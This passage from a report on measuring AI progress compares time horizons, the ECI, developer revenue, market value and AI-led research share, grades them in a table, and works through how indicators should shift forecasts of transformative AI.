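People can understand the time horizon without knowing anything about benchmarks, because a day's programming work is a familiar idea. But long tasks are expensive to design and time, and METR ran short of them. In May 2026 it estimated a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. This made the measure least precise for the models people most wanted to know about. The measure also covers mainly software work, and Soto and colleagues point out that it shows what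 is technically feasible, not whether a company would save money by using the model.

The ECI costs less to produce and is less likely to saturate, because researchers can add harder benchmarks and fit them to the same scale. It rose steadily throughout the period when the training compute record did not. In 2026 it was the best public measure for tracking general capability.

The ECI is less useful as a measure of danger. A score of 167 has no meaning outside the index, unlike a time horizon of two days. Because the score combines many tests, two models with the same ECI can differ a lot in their ability to hack computers or help someone make a weapon. A developer can also raise the score somewhat by training for the tests, though this would be harder with all the benchmarks at once than with one.

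### Revenue and market value

Developer revenue rises when customers find AI useful enough to pay for, which can happen years before productivity statistics change. OpenAI's annualized revenue was $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. In late September 2026, Axios put it near $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. That is only about 0.2% of US GDP, so revenue could triple every year for a while before the growth was noticeable in the national accounts.

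Revenue can also fail to reflect dangerous capabilities. OpenAI restricted the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers, so the model's most dangerous abilities brought in very little money. Revenue can also understate growth in use when prices fall.

Market value is more forward-looking than GDP, and Kokotajlo prefers it. Investors try to anticipate profits years away, and market prices reflect their estimates daily. Soto and colleagues note that financial markets have responded strongly to news about AI, while output and employment have shown only limited signs of change.

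Share prices also respond to interest rates, debt and investors' mood. On 13 October 2026, South Korea's main share index fell by 5.5% as investors across Asia sold AI-related shares, The Korea Times reports. Such a fall may mean that investors doubt whether companies can recover their costs, which can happen even if the technology is improving as fast as before.

High share prices also raise GDP, because people who own shares spend more. GDP growth in 2026 therefore partly reflected investors' hopes for AI, and shouldn't count as independent evidence that those hopes were justified.

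### Measures of AI-led research

If AI systems start doing most of the work of improving AI, progress could speed up well before it affects GDP and without any jump in training compute. Anthropic tries to measure AI's share of this work directly. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

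A measure like this could give early warning of the change that would matter most, and its natural upper limit is full automation. But it is currently very hard to interpret. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and outsiders can't repeat them. Another company might distinguish differently between leading a project and helping with it. The share of work that AI does also doesn't directly show how fast research is progressing. If AI took over 26% of the work and people did the rest no faster than before, research that had taken 100 days would still take at least 74, making it at most about 35% faster.

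Companies could inflate the measure to impress investors or understate it to keep regulators away. The measure would be far more useful if several companies used the same definition and let outsiders check the results.

The table shows grades for all eight measures on the five tests, with general capability as the target for the first test. The grades are judgments based on the evidence above, and a regulator who can demand company records would have reason to give higher grades for measurement.

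| Measure | Stable relation | Lead time | Public measurement | Danger level | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Fair | Good for developers, poor for the public | Poor | None | Fair |
| GDP growth | Poor | Poor | Good, but late | None | Fair |
| Compute stock | Fair | Good | Fair | None | Fair |
| Time horizon | Good | Fair | Fair up to 16 hours | None agreed | Fair |
| ECI | Good | Fair | Good | None | Good |
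| Developer revenue | Fair | Fair | Fair | None | Poor |
| Market value | Poor | Fair | Good | None | Poor |
| AI-led research | Unknown | Potentially good | Poor | None agreed | Poor |

### Which measures change forecasters' minds

No published study appears to have tested whether news about compute or news about GDP changes forecasts of AI risk more. Forecasters who have explained why they changed their minds mostly cite what models can do. Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI ten years earlier when AI improved faster than she had expected, even though economic growth had not accelerated. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, also uses this kind of evidence. Its paper *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) argues from recent benchmark results that the median expert is substantially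 underestimating progress.

How much GDP should change a forecast depends on what the forecaster expected it to do. Suppose two people both give transformative AI by 2032 a 50% chance. One agrees with Kokotajlo that growth comes late, and thinks ordinary growth in 2026 is 95% likely if transformative AI is on the way and 99% likely if it isn't. After seeing ordinary growth, this person should lower the forecast to 49%. The other expects growth to rise years in advance, and gives ordinary growth only a 20% chance if transformative AI is on the way. This person should lower the forecast to 17%. These numbers are invented to illustrate why the GDP figures for 2025 and 2026 can't settle the argument between the two.

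Researchers could measure the value of each indicator by asking forecasters conditional questions, such as what risk they would expect if US growth passed 5% for two years running, or if a training run reached 10²⁸ FLOP by 2028. If an event has probability q, the average change in the forecast is

q × |p₁ − p| + (1 − q) × |p₀ − p|

where p is the current forecast, p₁ the forecast if the event happens and p₀ the forecast if it doesn't.

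Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 10%. A growth boom has a 5% chance of happening and would raise the forecast to 40%, while its absence would lower it to about 8.4%. A large training run has a 50% chance of happening and would raise the forecast to 13%, while its absence would lower it to 7%. Either indicator would move the forecast by 3 points on average. A GDP indicator that almost never moves could therefore be worth as much to this forecaster as a compute indicator that moves often, but in most years it would provide almost no information.
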